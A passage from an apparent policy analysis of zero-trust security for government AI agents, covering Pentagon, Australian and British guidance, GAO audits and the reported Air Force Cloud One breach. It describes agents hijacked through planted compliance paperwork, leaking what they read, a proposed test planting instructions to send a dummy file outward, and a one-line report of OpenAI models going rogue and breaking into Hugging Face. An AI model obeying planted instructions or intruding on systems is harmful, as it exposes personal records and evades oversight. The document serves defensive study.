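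A shortage of computing power may push the department towards weaker models. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the department lacked capacity and should match the size of each model to the job. That would save money, but some small models are far easier to hijack, as the tests with planted compliance paperwork showed. A small model is reasonable for sorting public documents but not for an agent that reads outside email and can open personnel files.

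### Australia and Britain

Australia's digital agency, the DTA, is more encouraging about agents than the country's signals directorate. In June, a month after the joint guidance, it published an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard (DTA, 2026). The addendum covers an agent's whole life, including its design, memory, evaluation and shutdown. Under the addendum, authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, change what it is doing and stop it.

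The DTA presents this as best practice for agencies that want more autonomous systems. Lucy Poole, its deputy chief executive, says agents could, for example, pull together data for compliance reviews and collect the information staff need to approve applications for services. The second task is close to the benefits assistant's job. That job involves bank details and medical letters, so it falls outside the non-sensitive tasks the signals directorate recommends.

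The two positions are only partly compatible. An agent that gathers evidence and leaves the decision to a caseworker cannot wrongly stop a payment by itself, but it still has to read the evidence, and a hijacked agent can leak what it reads.

The DTA also strongly emphasises continuous human supervision. The experiments on approval only weakly support this, and watching an agent make hundreds of calls in real time is unlikely to be easier than approving them one at a time. Being able to stop an agent is valuable, but there must be a way to detect when to stop it that does not depend on a tired supervisor.

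British guidance leaves more to each department's judgement. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. A code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, is voluntary. The National Cyber Security Centre gives the most restrictive advice, both in the joint guidance and in David C's suggestion that some systems should not use a language model.

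The Pentagon has 91 activities to complete by a set date, so its progress is easier to audit than that of a British department following broad principles, which can't be measured as a percentage complete. But Pentagon components can also get credit for completing activities that do little to protect them.

### Progress so far

Almost two years after the budget office's September 2024 deadline, GAO found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies still had incomplete plans. Officials cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agencies agreed, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

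GAO told at least four departments, including Health and Human Services and Energy, to improve their plans for identifying every actor in their systems. In zero trust, actors include both people and the service accounts that programs use. A department that does not know which service accounts it has will struggle to tell which ones belong to AI agents, let alone limit what those agents can do.

GAO also told the Department of Homeland Security to document how mature zero trust is on all its most important systems. The scale for measuring this came from CISA, which is part of the department.

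GAO assessed agencies' plans and interviewed officials, and agencies were still implementing zero trust while their plans were incomplete. An agency's systems may therefore be more or less secure than the quality of its plan suggests.

Pentagon figures measure the work more directly. By February 2025, its components had completed 14% of target-level zero-trust activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero-trust office, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done".

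The department had published its strategy 28 months earlier, so it had averaged half a percentage point a month. To finish the other 86% in the remaining 31 months, it would have to average about 2.8 points a month, more than five times as fast. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because components may spend a long time installing shared tools and then complete many activities at once. But the deadline is now less than ten months away, and a figure from February 2025 is too old to show whether the pace has increased.

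Two other reviews from 2025 had mixed results. The DoD Inspector General examined 11 of 45 component plans and found all the required elements in seven. GAO sent a questionnaire to 24 major business IT programmes. Twenty reported that they were implementing zero trust, and four reported that they had no plan to do so by the deadline.

Staff may be unable to run a zero-trust system even after the activity to set it up is complete. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared IT. In November 2026, he said that giving a combatant command a complex zero-trust system and expecting good results without training was "a dream". Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, reports that Stanton also wants standard designs across the department, because automatic changes to a complicated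 network could have serious side effects.

Stanton wants AI agents to help defend those networks because human defenders may be too slow against attackers who use AI. His argument about speed is strong, but changing firewall settings is far from a low-risk task, and DISA would be giving an agent that can do it some of the most dangerous permissions on the network.

He also argued that the Pentagon needs no special defences against AI models that go rogue, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, because the defences that keep out other intruders also work against AI. This is reasonable for an AI system attacking from outside, but it does not cover an agent that the Pentagon itself has let in, with a genuine identity and permission to use its tools.

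### A search for a new identity system

The policy decision point can apply good rules only if it can identify who or what is making a request. In 2025, the Pentagon made DISA responsible for a department-wide identity system that works up to the secret level, with a deadline of September 2027. On 6 November 2026, DISA asked companies to propose a prototype.

Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, describes the faults that DISA lists in the present system:

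- It keeps identities in a fragmented set of directories.
- The software that lets people use another service's systems causes "severe latency", or long delays.
- Its older permission models cannot evaluate facts about a user as they change.
- Some of its workflows fail to keep roles separate, which breaks rules on financial control.

The third fault undermines a core part of zero trust, since a decision point that cannot register a change of job will keep approving requests based on the old job. Long delays are also worse for agents than for people, because an agent may need a fresh decision for each of hundreds of tool calls. Such delays would tempt administrators to save and reuse old approvals.

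DISA calls the identity system the "critical first layer" of the Pentagon's zero-trust design. It gave companies until 30 November 2026 to send proposals, which left only ten months to choose a supplier, test the prototype and move users across without unplanned interruptions. DISA has not published its detailed requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new system will give AI agents their own identities.

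### The Cloud One breach

On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relied on five anonymous sources. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It runs applications for pay, personnel and maintenance, and one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

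Two sources said staff discovered the intrusion within the past month or so, while upgrading the system. One said the hackers had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administrators use to manage the rest of it. Investigators called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage.

The Pentagon neither confirmed nor specifically denied the reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One, and the Air Force would not comment on specific systems. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. According to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026), a source told the Associated Press that the breach had not reached classified systems, while NBC News reported that it might have exposed sensitive data.

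No published account establishes that the hackers used AI. Reuters mentioned widespread anxiety about AI-powered intrusions, but only as background. The hackers may have used AI to find the vulnerability, as many attackers now could, or found it another way.

The breach attracted attention partly because Cloud One has a zero-trust architecture (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*). In 2023, its leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in. If the source is right about the control plane, the hackers reached the place where administrators set permissions. An attacker with enough control there can change the rules, and the gateways will then enforce the new ones as designed. If an AI assistant ran on such a platform, an intruder could widen the assistant's access without tampering with the model.

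But the reports do not show that the idea of zero trust is flawed. Nobody has said publicly whether the faulty software was part of the access controls, or whether other controls stopped the hackers from going further. It is also unclear how much of zero trust was in place. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* (April 2025) describes work on dividing networks into small segments as part of a programme that still had more than two years to run.

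John Kindervag, who popularised the term zero trust and now works for a security company, defended the approach without commenting on Cloud One directly. He told Bernstein that if a system described as zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". This may often be true, but blaming every breach on poor application makes zero trust almost impossible to test. It would also be odd to call a software vulnerability in the control plane a policy failure, since hackers can exploit one even when every written rule is right.

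In response to the breach, the Air Force paused moving applications to Cloud One, and its staff could not update those already there. This stopped them from fixing a batch of serious vulnerabilities that had just become public. An agency that relies on a central platform needs a safe way to install urgent fixes while investigators examine it.

### The missing field evidence

These audits count plans, completed activities and questionnaire answers, but none measures whether zero trust has made a government AI system safer. The Five Eyes agencies support much of their advice with invented scenarios and experience from ordinary IT. That experience is a good reason to expect narrow permissions to limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it is a weaker guide to how well filters, human approval and other controls that depend on the behavior of people and models work.

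The best measurements of these controls come from benchmarks, simulations and studies with paid participants. In such tests, researchers know where the attacks are and can count how many succeed. Government networks have old databases and missing labels, and staff take shortcuts, so a design that stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark might do much worse on a government network.

The Pentagon is in a good position to test whether narrower permissions reduce leaks, because it has so many agents on one portal. Testers could plant harmless instructions, such as an order to send a dummy file to an outside address, in documents that a random sample of those agents read. They could then narrow the permissions of half the sample, repeat the test, and publish how many dummy files got out and how much legitimate work the new limits blocked.
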